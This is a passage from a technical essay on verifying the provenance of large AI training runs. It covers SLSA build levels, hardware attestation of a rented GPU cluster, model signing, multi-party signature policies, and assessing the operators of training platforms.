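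The lab in the example couldn't claim any of these levels, because the track doesn't yet cover bare metal. The proposed revision also drops the "TODO" heading for distributed builds without saying how a job on many machines should work. SLSA's *Tracks* and *Current activities* still describe the track as a draft, so for now a lab can use it only as a design guide.

### Attesting 256 nodes as one job

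The 256 nodes in the example form one build environment, so every node must be attested. Each node needs a quote for its confidential virtual machine, covering the firmware, kernel, initial file system and the program that launches training. It also needs a report from each of its eight GPUs. That makes 256 quotes and 2,048 GPU reports, or 2,304 signed statements. If all the nodes start from the same image on the same hardware, one set of reference values should work for all of them.

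A machine's boot quote doesn't show that the machine trained the model unless something ties the quote to the training run. A lab could start 256 good nodes, collect their quotes, and train the model somewhere else. In SLSA's draft, a program on each machine (the "build agent") signs a statement that binds the machine's boot quote to the build's ID when the control plane assigns the job. SLSA designed this for builds that run on one machine.

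For 256 machines, the lab would have to extend the idea. Each node could create a key pair inside its protected memory and include this value in its quote:

H(job ID ‖ nonce ‖ the node's public key)

The controller would check all the quotes and publish a list of the 256 public keys. The launch program, which is part of the measured image, would then accept gradients (the updates that nodes exchange at each training step) only over connections from keys on the list. Quotes can show which machines took part but can't rule out others, so without this restriction a 257th node with no quote could join and influence the weights. When training finished, one of the listed nodes would hash the final weights and request a quote that included the hash, to tie the model to the job.

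The BlueField cards and network switches could stay outside the trusted set if the nodes encrypted everything they sent through this hardware. The provider could still cut off the traffic but couldn't alter it without the nodes detecting the change.

Suppose the provider replaces a node on day 12. The new machine boots the same image and sends one quote and eight GPU reports with a fresh nonce. If they pass, the controller publishes a second list with the new key in place of the old one, and the job resumes from the last checkpoint. The provenance then needs both lists and the training step at which the second took effect. If the new processor has different firmware, the quote won't match until someone at the lab approves another reference value. The lab would be wise to approve the likely versions beforehand, because 2,040 GPUs would sit idle during the wait.

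This would also defeat the earlier attack in which a technician restarts a node from an edited disk. The restarted node would have to send a new quote, and its measurements wouldn't match the expected values. The technician could still stop the node from running, since attestation doesn't guarantee availability.

If the whole job restarted once a day, the run would produce about 69,000 signed statements. A laptop could check them in minutes if the lab published them. At Level 3, SLSA's proposed revision requires only that the provenance include the control plane's signed results from its own checks. An outside verifier who received only those results would have to trust the lab that the statements were valid.

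### Code and data that arrive after boot

A launch measurement covers the image but not the researcher's code or the training data, because those arrive later. The verifier in the example asked about the code and the data.

*Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for ordinary software. The system boots a public image in a TEE and starts a small observer program, which runs the build in a sandbox. The sandbox downloads the source and reports its hash to the observer before any of the project's own code runs. The observer accepts that hash only once, so a malicious build script can't replace it later. When the build ends, the hardware signs a statement covering the image, the source hash and the output hash, and a public log keeps a copy. The sandbox is necessary because the hardware's guarantees about what is running stop at boot, and the TEE keeps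 the host out but doesn't prevent programs inside it from interfering with each other.

The researchers built eleven targets, including the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler. Starting the protected machine took about 42 seconds. Building all eleven in a row took 1 hour 34 minutes, 14% longer than the 1 hour 22 minutes on an ordinary host. With a more restrictive sandbox, the increase was 62%. They also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks, and it found no attack that would go undetected if the verifier made all the required checks. That proof assumes that the TEE is not compromised.

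The design suits a training cluster quite well, with the launch program as the observer. It would fetch the commit and data manifest, record both hashes, and check each piece of data against the manifest as the job read it, so the provider's storage couldn't substitute anything. However, the prototype doesn't remove the provider from the trusted parties, because it runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves, where AWS's own hardware signs the result. The enclaves also have no direct access to other devices, which rules out GPU training. Another idea from the same work is to repeat a build on chips from several makers, so that a verifier needs to trust only one of them. That requires identical outputs, which a large training run isn't guaranteed to produce.

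*Attestable Builds* records a build's inputs and outputs. *Attestable Build Chain* (Muto and Suzaki, 2026) also records the build process. The Linux kernel logs a hash of the files and tools that the build uses, and a virtual TPM protects the log. The TPM runs inside the AMD confidential machine, where the provider cannot access it. In tests, verification correctly failed when the researchers used an unapproved tool or falsified the list of components. The extra measurement slows builds, so Muto and Suzaki recommend it more for releases than for everyday development.

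On a training node, a log like this could reveal a file that somebody sideloaded on day 19. Logging a dataset of many terabytes would be much harder, because hashing takes time and the log would be enormous. A log entry showing that a job opened a file also doesn't prove that the job trained on it.

The closest published system for machine learning is *Atlas* (2025), which works with Kubeflow, a tool for running training pipelines on Kubernetes. A helper container runs beside each step, hashes the input and output datasets and models, and obtains an Intel TDX attestation of the environment. Each signed record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through earlier stages. A 30-day run with many restarts needs this chain because the provider's storage could otherwise return a genuine but outdated checkpoint and undo several days of training unnoticed.

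*Atlas* reports a training overhead below 8%, mostly from generating the records, but calls the tests preliminary. The case studies are a BERT language model and a search-ranking model, both much smaller than the one in the example. *Atlas* leaves GPU attestation and training across several nodes for future work. It also notes that traditional supercomputing schedulers often lack the monitoring it needs, which is a problem for labs that use Slurm.

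A lab may not want to publish its training code. *Attestable Audit* (2026) therefore has the attested builder release only hashes of the source and build settings, along with the measurement of the result. The builder must be open source and reproducible, or at least have public binaries. A verifier would learn that some fixed piece of code produced the result, and an auditor who later saw the code under a confidentiality agreement could check that it was the same code.

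### What confidential training costs

Early measurements of confidential training on several GPUs showed large slowdowns. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that a training step on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average as it did without protection. Training GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019, was 41.6 times slower. In the method they tested, GPUs pass gradients around a ring in many small messages, and both the sender and the receiver must do cryptographic work for each one. Grouping the gradients into larger messages reduced the slowdown on GPT-2-XL to 3.03 times, which is still impractical for a month-long run.

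Asad and Grunseid report a far smaller overhead on Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. When they trained on eight of them in one server, the overhead was 10 to 13%, nearly all of it from encrypting traffic between the GPUs. They tested different models with different software, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the chips. Grunseid also works for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure. But every comparison used the same machine with confidential mode on and off, which is the right way to measure the overhead.

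At that rate, the 30-day run would take three or four days longer and use roughly 150,000 to 190,000 extra GPU-hours. The real figure for 256 nodes could be quite different, because Asad and Grunseid left out attestation time and didn't measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect. Confidential mode also disables Nvidia's detailed profiling tools because their measurements could leak protected data. This would make it harder for engineers to find out why a run was slow.

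A lab might accept this drawback because confidential mode also hides the weights from the provider. I expect more labs to adopt the technology for secrecy than for provenance.

### Physical attacks and the party that holds the machines

Three sets of findings from autumn 2025 weakened the case for relying on this hardware. The attacks all required physical access to a server, and the equipment cost from about $50 to under $1,000.

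Battering RAM affected servers with older DDR4 memory. On AMD machines, an attacker could make a tampered virtual machine pass attestation. On Intel machines, the attacker could read and change memory protected by SGX, an older Intel technology that shields single programs. WireTap, also on DDR4, let researchers extract an SGX signing key and forge quotes. TEE.fail extended this kind of attack to current servers with DDR5 memory, including those using Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. The researchers also used forged processor quotes to undermine Nvidia's confidential mode, so that a verifier could believe a GPU workload was protected when it wasn't.

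Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia pointed to physical security around the machines as a way to reduce the risk. These replies are consistent with the products' published limits, and SLSA's draft track also excludes physical attacks. Arko and Asad say that whoever hosts the hardware can break its guarantees with such attacks.

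Hardware attestation does not remove the cloud provider from the trusted parties, because the remaining attacks require physical access and the provider hosts the hardware. It does stop a remote intruder, a careless administrator, and an employee who has a password but no physical access. To tamper with a node, a neocloud technician would have to take it out of service and fit a device, and would probably have to get past cameras and colleagues. The provider could arrange this more easily, but would risk contracts worth billions.

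A stolen signing key worries me more than a tampered node, because the thief can use it anywhere. *Attestable Builds* treats it as a safeguard that tampering with a build requires access while the build is running. With an extracted key, an attacker can write a false attestation quote months later for a build that never happened. The attacker need not be the provider. A lab could buy one server of the right model, extract its key, and sign quotes that misreport what other nodes were running.

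*Attestable Builds* proposes that verifiers reject anything built on hardware that later proves insecure, and that developers then rebuild it. Rebuilding a compiler takes about an hour, but retraining the example model would take another 1.47 million GPU-hours. The second run could also be as doubtful as the first if the hardware has a physical weakness that its maker doesn't intend to fix.

Several proposals are meant to prove where a machine is. One, Proof of Cloud, would keep a public register of processor identifiers that somebody has checked against a known data centre. Others would tie a confidential machine's attestation quote to evidence from the provider's own TPM. A more general method is to time the chip's reply to a signed challenge. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server that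 sent the challenge.

These methods would help with the lab's back-room server. If the neocloud supplied the identifiers of its 256 nodes, a quote from any other processor would fail, and a forger would need a key from one of the listed machines. The methods don't help against the neocloud itself, because proving that a server is in its building only confirms that the neocloud can physically open it. Timing is even less precise, since it only places a server within 150 kilometres, and a thief with a stolen key could answer from anywhere in that range.

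### Running the control plane in an attested machine

The same hardware can also protect the control plane, where verifiers most have to trust the lab. The lab could run the Slurm controller and signing service inside a confidential virtual machine with no SSH access, and publish the image's source and expected measurement. The machine would create its signing key in protected memory and request an attestation quote that included a hash of the public key. A verifier who checked the quote would know which program held the key, not just that the lab held it.

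Running the controller under hardware attestation would take away much of the lab administrators' power over records. An engineer with root on the host could switch the controller off but couldn't edit its memory or copy its key. To change which fields the provenance contained, the lab would have to start a different image with a different measurement. The lab could do that without anyone's permission, so it would still be the platform operator, but verifiers would see that something had changed.

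Arko and Asad show that publishing the measurement is feasible for a build tool, Kettle. Anyone can rebuild Kettle's image from public source and confirm that its measurement matches the published one. Publishing a Slurm controller's measurement would be less useful, because the controller is a large program with many plugins and settings, and few outsiders would read all of it. I think the lab should attest the signing service first and keep it small enough for an auditor to review in a week.

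An attested signing service can still sign false information. If an ordinary Slurm controller reported that a job ran commit A when the nodes ran commit B, the service would produce a valid signature for the wrong commit. The service therefore has to get the hashes from attested nodes, so all 256 machines still have to be attested. Whoever controls the disk could also restore an older copy of the service's saved data. Regularly sending a hash of the job history to an outside log would expose the rollback.

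Keeping the signing service in the lab's office made sense when the danger was that the neocloud might steal the key. Once the verifier's concern is the lab, the office is the worst place for an attested control plane, because the lab would have physical access to hardware that is supposed to restrain it. Putting the machine at the neocloud would be better in that respect, but the neocloud already holds the nodes. A third company's data centre would be better still, because neither the lab nor the neocloud would have physical access to the control plane. Falsifying a record would then require a flaw in the image or the chip, or help from somebody at that company.

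## Whose signatures should an outside verifier require?

A signature adds protection only for facts that its signer observed. The possible signers already include the researcher, the lab, the neocloud and the chip makers, and an attested control plane in a third company's data centre would add another. A cautious verifier might ask all of them to sign, but most of those signatures would add little protection.

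Suppose the neocloud in the 256-node example countersigned the lab's provenance. Its signature would date the file and keep the lab from quietly rewriting it later. But the neocloud never saw the commit or the data manifest, so its signature wouldn't make the lab's claim about the commit any more likely to be true.

### What each signer can know

| Signer | What it can know at first hand | What it can't know |
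|---|---|---|
| Researcher | The commit, data and settings she asked for, and why she intervened in the run | Whether the nodes ran what she asked for |
| Lab's control plane | The job it accepted, the nodes it chose, each restart, and the hashes of anything it fetched itself | What a node did with the code and data afterwards, without a quote from that node |
| Cloud provider | Machines, dates, account and repairs; with a managed scheduler, also the job records | The contents of the code and data |
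| Hardware maker | That a signing key belongs to a genuine chip | Anything about the run |
| Independent auditor | What the auditor inspected or repeated | What happened when the auditor wasn't looking |

A hardware quote adds the chip's own measurements of what a server loaded to its maker's word that the chip is genuine.

The same test applies to each field of a signed statement. At Build Level 2, SLSA allows a tenant to fill in resolvedDependencies, the field that holds the data manifest's hash in the example, so the control plane may be signing a hash that the researcher typed herself. At Level 3, the control plane must generate or verify that field, so it must fetch the manifest and compute the hash.

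A signer doesn't have to run the build, as long as it gets its facts from the system that does. SignPath, which signs software for others, takes the contents of its provenance from the build system's control plane and keeps the signing key away from the build steps. Its documentation states what SignPath guarantees for each SLSA requirement. A verifier could reasonably ask a lab and a neocloud for similar documentation before accepting either one's signature.

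### What a signed model proves

Some published models already carry signatures, but these cover less than provenance does. The Open Source Security Foundation has a standard format for them, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer lists every file in the model with its hash and signs the whole list. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that the expected publisher released it and that nobody has altered it since. In June 2025, the group still hoped to add other details later, including training data sources and hardware.

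The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends this format. According to CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), Nvidia has signed every model it has published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. A downloader can use those signatures to confirm that the files came from Nvidia, but they would still verify if somebody had slipped bad data into the training set.

CoSAI separates three kinds of claim. An integrity claim gives a model's hash, a provenance claim gives the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim gives some other fact, such as a test score. Each ends with the words "as attested by identity A". An OMS signature carries the integrity claim and can carry the other two if someone adds them, but it doesn't show that they are true.

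Under CoSAI's approach, consumers decide whether they trust an identity, check its signature, and then believe the signed claims. If a claim turns out to be false, they trust that identity less in future. This works well for claims people can test, like a benchmark score. But a false claim about training data may never be discovered, because nobody can read the data back out of the weights. A lab that expects never to be caught has little reason to worry about losing trust.

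The time of signing also matters. CoSAI warns that a malicious insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication, and recommends attestations at both points. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, describe the same gap: nothing on a model hub indicates that an uploaded model matches what the training was meant to produce. In the example, the signing service might sign the weights' hash on day 30 and the release team on day 45. If the hashes match, nobody swapped the file in between. If the lab compressed the weights before release, the hashes will differ, and the compression step needs its own provenance.

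A verifier also has to know what kind of identity signed. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, describes a common method in which the training workflow gets a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The certificate can name either the developer or the workload, meaning the automated job. If it names the developer, the signature is a researcher's. A researcher can still control what gets signed in the workload's name, because the Sigstore team plans for signing to happen automatically when the training code saves the model. Someone who controls that code could have it save and sign a different file. The team describes trusted provenance for machine learning as a future step.

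Sigstore also enters each signature in a transparency log, a public record that people can add to but not edit. If somebody is watching the log, the company can find out when a rogue employee releases a model in its name. A lab that wants to keep its model names private could run its own copy of the whole system, and GitLab's *Sign artifacts and container images with self-hosted Sigstore* explains how to set one up. But then the lab would control both the certificates and the log. An outsider should prefer a log run by a third party, as SLSA recommends.

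### Accepting only known pairs

In SLSA, a verifier's roots of trust are the pairs of key and builder.id that it accepts. The verifier sets a maximum Build Level for each pair in advance, based on what it knows about the platform. In SLSA's own sample, one builder claims Level 3 in its identifier, but the verifier trusts it only up to Level 2.

A configuration for the 256-node run might look like this. The syntax is invented, and short names stand in for the real keys and identifiers.

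```
accept_provenance_from:
  - signer:      lab-release-key
    builder.id:  lab-release-on-neocloud
    max_level:   3
  - signer:      lab-research-key
    builder.id:  lab-research-on-neocloud
    max_level:   1

require_for_release:
  statement_type:       SLSA provenance
  minimum_level:        3
  code_repository:      lab/pretraining
  data_manifest:        the published manifest
  unknown_parameters:   reject
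  earlier_checkpoints:  same signer and builder.id

also_require:
  - signer:     neocloud-records-key
    statement:  256 nodes rented to the lab for the whole run
```

When the provenance arrives, the verifier checks the signature and hash as usual, confirms that the statement is provenance, and looks up the pair of signing key and build platform. A statement signed with the research key that names the release platform matches no pair on the list. SLSA treats an unlisted pair as Level 1 by default, and the statement fails because the configuration requires a higher level. Without that minimum, the verifier could accept a Level 1 record for a release.

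The line for the statement type guards against a mistake GitHub once made in its own tool. According to GitHub's *Recent improvements to Artifact Attestations* (2025), verification used to succeed if a file had any attestation, even a signed list of the program's components, which doesn't show how the program was built. The tool now looks for provenance by default. The equivalent mistake with models would be to accept a signed benchmark score as proof of how the lab trained the weights.

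The neocloud uses its key to sign only the rental statement. If somebody stole that key and signed provenance with it, the provenance would again drop to Level 1.

The verifier needs to know which repository and manifest to expect, and SLSA lets the producer supply those expectations, with some protection against one person changing them alone. That is fine for a customer who mostly worries about a rogue employee. A verifier who doubts the lab should write down the expected values before the run starts, or at least before the lab knows which questions the verifier will ask. Anyone who has seen no evidence of how the lab isolates its jobs should trust the release pair only to Level 2 and decide whether that is good enough.

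### Refusing a build because of whose machine it ran on

Software verifiers can already check whether a build ran on the build service's machines or a customer's. Sigstore requires a build service that wants certificates for its automated jobs to disclose this as the "Runner Environment". GitHub's certificates, for example, can contain the value "github-hosted". GitLab, Buildkite and Codefresh also supply the information, and the sample GitLab token in Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio* contains the value "gitlab-hosted".

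The manual page for GitHub's *gh attestation verify* lists an option, "deny-self-hosted-runners", that rejects any attestation from a customer's own machine. The option is off by default, which makes sense because a company checking its own builds may trust its own machines more than GitHub's.

The flag is trustworthy because GitHub sets it. GitHub knows directly whether it owns a machine, and the customer who attached the machine can't choose the value. On a rented cluster, the lab runs the control plane, so the lab would be setting a flag about someone else's machines. A dishonest lab could enter the neocloud's name for a run that took place on the lab's own machines, so the neocloud would have to confirm the entry.

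Two values are also too few for training, because "self-hosted" would cover a neocloud's racks, a lab's own building and any server a researcher had connected to the scheduler. A useful version would specify the provider and the form of rental, so that a verifier could accept bare metal from one neocloud and refuse virtual machines from another.

GitHub's tool is also a good model for how narrowly to identify a signer. A user can require only that the signing workflow belong to a certain organization, or can name the exact workflow. A verifier that applied the looser setting to the lab would accept any key the lab owns, including the one for the research partition.

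### Requiring several signatures

A verifier can require more than one party to sign for the same step. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) presents a framework that supports this, and SLSA now recommends the framework's attestation format. The owner of a software project signs a "layout", which lists the steps of production, the keys that may sign for each step, and a threshold k. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the files that went in and came out. Verification fails unless at least k of the permitted keys have signed for the step, and the signers are supposed to have done the same work and got the same result. With a threshold of two, an attacker who steals only one key can't produce enough signatures to pass verification.

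Several institutions independently rebuild each package in Debian, a Linux distribution, and sign the result. Users can set their machines to accept a package only if some chosen number, k, of these institutions produced an identical file. An attacker then has to compromise k of the rebuilders as well as Debian's own build machines to get a tampered package accepted.

Repeating a whole training run isn't practical, but the steps before and after it are cheaper and easier to repeat. Two parties can each hash the same data manifest or convert the same checkpoint to the release format, and their results should match. Two people can also approve the same commit. Torres-Arias and colleagues suggest something similar for software, with two parties signing the tag that marks a release. For the example run, a verifier could require two signatures on the commit, the manifest and the published files,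 and accept one for the month of training in between.

The researcher can't be trusted to write the provenance, but her signature is still useful because she knows which commit she meant to run. If she signs that commit with a key the administrators don't hold, an administrator who substitutes other code can't produce her signature for it. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, uses signatures this way. Its developers sign source code with hardware keys, and an automated pipeline turns the code into a package. The customer's installer then opens the package and compares the files with the signed source, so an attacker who compromises the pipeline can't get customers to accept code that no developer released.

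That last comparison is possible because the packages contain their own source code. Weights don't contain the training script, so somebody still has to confirm that the nodes ran the commit she signed.

In-toto relies on the project owner being honest. Torres-Arias and colleagues found that a thief with the owner's key could redefine the layout and control the entire supply chain. By the same logic, a lab that writes its own layout chooses whose signatures count. It could meet a threshold of three signatures with three keys on one engineer's laptop. A verifier who doubts the lab has to decide which keys to accept, and should know who holds each one.

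### Five adversaries and five policies

SLSA's definition of the adversary's goal fits training well. Suppose a build with parameters P would produce artifact X, and a build with parameters P′ would produce artifact Y. The adversary wants provenance stating that P produced Y. In the example, P is the published commit and data manifest, and Y is a set of weights that somebody trained on other data or altered. A policy stops this attack if at least one required signer would notice it or refuse to sign.

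The table assumes that the lab's release platform meets Level 3 and that the provider signs only its rental and repair records. The hardware quotes cover every node and GPU, the machine image allows no logins, and a measured launch program records the code and data. The last policy adds a check by someone independent of both companies, who might rerun the training between two signed checkpoints.

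| Adversary | Researcher signs | Lab's control plane signs | Lab and provider sign | Lab signs, with hardware quotes | Quotes plus an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| One lab administrator | Fails | Fails, unless the lab has divided the power | Same, though the provider may expose a crude lie | Mostly holds | Mostly holds |
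| A provider employee without physical access | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds, unless the hardware has a flaw | Holds, with a second chance to catch a flaw |
| Someone with physical access | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails against a skilled attacker | May catch it |
| The lab as an organization | Fails | Fails | Mostly fails | Partly holds | Depends on the check |

If a single researcher signs the provenance alone, she can write whatever she likes in it. Under the other policies, the control plane writes the record, and she can't reach its key or change the job without leaving an entry. But if she openly puts poisoned data in the manifest, the provenance will be accurate, and the verifier has to find the problem by looking at the data.

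**If one lab administrator secretly changes a job**, the researcher's signature alone won't reveal it, because she will honestly describe the job she asked for. The control plane's signature won't reveal it either, unless the lab has different people control the nodes and the signing service. The provider's signature helps only if the change affects something the provider can see. The provider wouldn't notice a swapped dataset, for example, because the job would still use the same 256 nodes for the same 30 days. With quotes, the administrator can't get into the nodes, and if she gives them the wrong files, the launch program records hashes that don't match the right ones. She might still find a flaw in the image, or persuade colleagues to approve a bad one as the reference.

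If **a provider employee** restarts a node from an altered disk, the researcher and the control plane will still record only the job they started. Adding the provider's signature doesn't help, even if the company is honest, because it can truthfully confirm that it rented out 256 nodes without knowing that one of its staff altered one. A quote from the altered node would expose the change.

Someone with physical access to the machines can also defeat the hardware policy, using the physical attacks of autumn 2025. An independent check may catch the result, but the odds depend on how long the tampering lasted. If an auditor repeats a randomly chosen 1% of the run's 720 hours, an hour of tampering has about a 1% chance of falling in the sample. Weights that came from an entirely different dataset would be much harder to hide, because almost any stretch the auditor repeated would give a different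 result.

If the lab as an organization is dishonest, none of its internal signatures can be trusted, because management can instruct everyone who holds a key. The provider can contradict a lab that exaggerates the number of machines or misstates the dates, but not one that lies about the data. Hardware quotes are stronger evidence, as long as the verifier has the source of the image and the lab has never had physical access to the machines. The lab could still forge a quote using a server it bought and broke into.

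SLSA doesn't cover that last adversary. Its example is SpySheriff, malware that its producer sold as protection against spyware. The standard offers no solution for closed-source software, and for open-source software it can at most force the code into public view, where someone may notice the problem. A lab that publishes its training code and manifest gives outsiders the same opportunity, but they can examine only what the lab claims to have run. Evidence against a dishonest lab has to come from outside the lab, whether from a provider's records, chips the lab can't open, or people who watch or repeat part of the work.

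### How much a second signature adds

Some invented numbers make the value of a second signer easier to judge. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that an attacker compromises the lab's signer and a 1% chance that one compromises the provider's, and that the two events are independent.

| Policy | Yearly chance that an attacker can get a false statement accepted |
|---|---|
| Accept either signature | 1 − (0.98 × 0.99) = 2.98% |
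| Require both | 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.02% |
| Require both, when compromising the provider also exposes the lab's key | 1% |

Accepting either signature is worse than relying on the lab alone, because it gives the attacker a second way in. Requiring both lowers the risk from once in about 34 years to once in 5,000 years.

Most of that improvement disappears if the lab keeps its signing key on the provider's machines. An attacker who breaks into the provider then gets both keys, so the risk rises to 1%, fifty times the figure for independent signers. If a break-in at the provider exposes the lab's key only with probability q, the risk is 0.01 × (q + (1 − q) × 0.02). When q is 10%, that is about 0.12%, still six times the independent figure.

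Signers can also lack independence because they run the same software. SLSA warns that if several rebuilders all run the same program, one flaw in it can compromise all of them. A lab and a neocloud that both installed the same open-source signing service would have the same problem, even if their machines were in different countries.

If a verifier requires both signatures, one broken signing service can block a legitimate release. With an auditor as a third signer, a threshold rule requiring any two of the three signatures lets the lab publish even when one signer is unavailable. If the auditor's risk is also 1%, this rule has a risk of about 0.05%.

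These calculations hold only when the signers vouch for the same fact. In the example, the lab signs the commit and the provider signs the rental. A thief with the lab's key can forge the commit and present it with the provider's genuine statement, so the provider's signature leaves the chance of a false commit at 2%. The 0.02% applies to facts that both companies know independently, such as how many nodes the run used and for how long.

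The lab can increase the number of facts that both it and the provider record by including the commit and manifest hashes in the job command it submits to a managed scheduler. Someone who steals the lab's key a year later then can't substitute a different commit without contradicting the provider's record, though a false hash entered at the start would still go undetected.

### Requirements for three verifiers

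The right set of signatures depends on whom the verifier already trusts.

| Evidence | Internal deployment gate | Customer | Regulator who doesn't trust the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance from the lab's release pair | Required, at Level 3 | Required, at the level the evidence supports | Required, as a claim to test |
| Publisher's signature on the model | Required | Required | Required |
| Author's and reviewer's signatures on the commit | Required | Useful | Of little value |
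| Provider's signed records | Not needed | For high-risk uses | Required, directly from the provider |
| Hardware quotes | Useful if the lab has them | For high-risk uses | Required, for every node and GPU |
| Independent check | Not needed | A signed summary | Required |

An internal deployment gate is the lab's own program for deciding whether a model may go into service. The lab can design it on the assumption that the company is trustworthy, and focus on mistakes, stolen passwords and a single rogue employee. In SLSA's example of a small software team, security staff keep the expected values in a database, and the machines check each program against it before running it. A lab can do the same, as long as the researchers who want their model deployed can't edit the database. The provider's signature would add little, because the lab already has its own rental records. Quotes are worth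 checking if the lab collects them, since they are the only item on the list that would expose a tampered node.

A customer usually trusts the lab enough to buy from it but can't see its private repositories, so checking that the provenance names "lab/pretraining" shows only that the lab is consistent. The customer can still use that consistency by saving the first release's provenance and asking for an explanation if a later release names a different signer or builder. Customers with bargaining power should write the requirement into the contract, as SLSA suggests for software vendors. A hospital or a bank might also ask for the provider's records and the quotes, but most buyers wouldn't know how to use 2,304 signed hardware statements.

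Those buyers can rely on someone else to check the evidence. SLSA has a format for a verification summary, in which one party records the result of checking an artifact's provenance. An auditor could examine the lab's confidential provenance and quotes and sign a summary that the lab gives to every customer. The auditor can vouch only that the evidence passed the check, because it did not observe the training.

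For a regulator who doesn't trust the lab, the lab's signature is useful mainly as a commitment, because a company that has signed a specific false statement will find it harder to blame a misunderstanding. The regulator should get the provider's records directly from the provider, since the lab could leave out inconvenient ones. It should also get all the raw quotes and supply the random nonces for them, so that the lab can't collect good quotes in advance for a run that never happens. An automatic service should issue the nonces, because a replacement node may need one at any hour. The independent check is for catching lies that the hardware doesn't catch, including those that start with a forged quote.

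The regulator also has to check that this evidence describes the model the lab releases or serves. A lab could train a clean model under perfect supervision and serve customers a different one. If the lab publishes the weights, anyone can hash them and compare the result with the provenance. If the lab offers the model only as an online service, an inspector or an attested server has to hash the weights used to answer customers' requests.

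## How can an outsider check the operator behind the signature?

Whoever wrote the sample policy for the 256-node run had to decide how far to trust the lab's release key, and chose Level 3. A signature can't determine that level, because it shows only who made a statement, not how well they run their platform. In 2020, attackers who had broken into the build system of SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, added malicious code to its products during the builds. The company then signed the products and shipped them as routine updates. Customers who checked the signature found it valid, because it was SolarWinds' own. SLSA uses the case as its example of an attack on the build process.

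SLSA's general advice is to "trust platforms, verify artifacts". A security engineer examines each build platform by hand, and software then checks every artifact the platform produces. This works best for a platform that builds thousands of packages. A lab may release only a few large models a year, so each examination covers far fewer artifacts, though each artifact is worth much more. If a GPU-hour costs $3, the example run costs about $4.4 million, and a $200,000 assessment would add less than 5%.

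### Putting SLSA's questions to a rented cluster

SLSA's *Verifying build platforms*, from version 1.1 of the standard, lists questions for the examiner. It describes three kinds of adversary: a contributor who can start their own builds, a maintainer who can also change the target project's configuration, and an administrator who can run any code on the platform. In the example, these could be a researcher on another team, the researcher who owns the release run, and an infrastructure engineer. A control that stops one may not stop the next. For instance, file permissions keep the other team's researcher out of the release job's directory, but the run's owner is supposed to have access.

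The questions are written for an operator who can answer all of them, but on a rented cluster another company has to answer some. The table lists the main questions, slightly adapted, with invented answers for the 256-node cluster, whose controller and signing service run on two servers in the lab's office.

| Area | Question | Who can answer | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | Which employees have physical access to the nodes? | Only the provider | The data centre's technicians; the lab doesn't know how many |
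| Administration | Which employees could log in to a node or open its console? | Both | Lab: six engineers with root. Provider: anyone who can use the management controllers |
| Administration | What would prevent or reveal abuse? | Both | Lab: two-person approval and logs stored off the cluster. Provider: badge records, cameras and console logs |
| Provenance generation | How does the control plane observe the build? | Lab | It reads Slurm's records and hashes the code it fetches; without hardware quotes, it can't tell what the nodes did with that code |
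| Provenance generation | Can a build finish without provenance? | Lab | Yes, if an engineer starts training outside Slurm |
| Environment creation | How does the control plane share data with the nodes? | Both | Through a file system on the provider's storage |
| Environment creation | What keeps the nodes away from the control plane's files and keys? | Lab | No node mounts the office servers' disks |
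| Environment creation | Could an earlier job or customer have left something behind? | Both | Lab: it reinstalls Linux before the run. Provider: it says it checks firmware and network cards between customers |
| Environment creation | How long could a compromised environment stay active? | Lab | Up to 30 days |
| Secrets | Where is the signing key, and who can use it? | Lab | In a hardware security module that two engineers administer |
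| Secrets | How often does the key change, and has the lab rehearsed losing it? | Lab | Once a year; no |

If the lab moved the signing service to a rented machine, the questions about secrets would need the provider's answers too.

An assessor used to software builds would probably object to the 30 days. A compiler may need its environment for only a few minutes, so an intruder who gets into one build has to break in again for the next. In the example, an intruder could keep access for the full 30 days. The lab could shorten that by reinstalling the nodes whenever the job restarts from a checkpoint.

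Another SLSA question is whether the operator can examine a compromised environment afterwards. When a rented node fails, the provider normally takes it away and may wipe or repair it before anyone suspects tampering. A lab that wants to investigate later needs a contract that requires the provider to keep the disk and console logs for an agreed time.

An outside verifier has no agreement with the neocloud and can't make it answer questions. The lab has the most bargaining power just before it signs the lease, so that is the time to add a clause allowing an independent assessor to question the neocloud.

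The assessor then has to test the answers. She could log in with an ordinary researcher's account and try to reach the signing key, or pick a finished job at random and ask the lab to trace it from submission to signed record. She could also compare the lab's six names with the administrators listed in Slurm's database and with everyone who has root access.

SLSA warns that a platform with the right access settings today may not keep them, and that people almost always end up with access they shouldn't have. This is one reason it requires signed provenance instead of inferring an artifact's history from the platform's settings. But provenance for a training run won't list everyone who had root access at the time, so the assessment should cover a period that includes the run.

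### Self-attestation or an outside assessor

SLSA lets operators answer the questions themselves or seek certification from a third-party auditor. It says operators who self-attest should publish their evidence, but evidence given to an auditor can stay private. An outsider may therefore see much more detail about a platform that no independent party has examined than about an audited one, for which only the verdict may be public. A regulator should ask for both the verdict and the evidence.

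Chainguard's *Proven, not promised* points out that SLSA has no universal certification programme. Chainguard, which sells software containers, hired the security firm Coalfire to assess the system that builds them. According to Chainguard, Coalfire examined build isolation, changes to the system, provenance generation and the protection of signing keys, and found that the system met Build Level 3.

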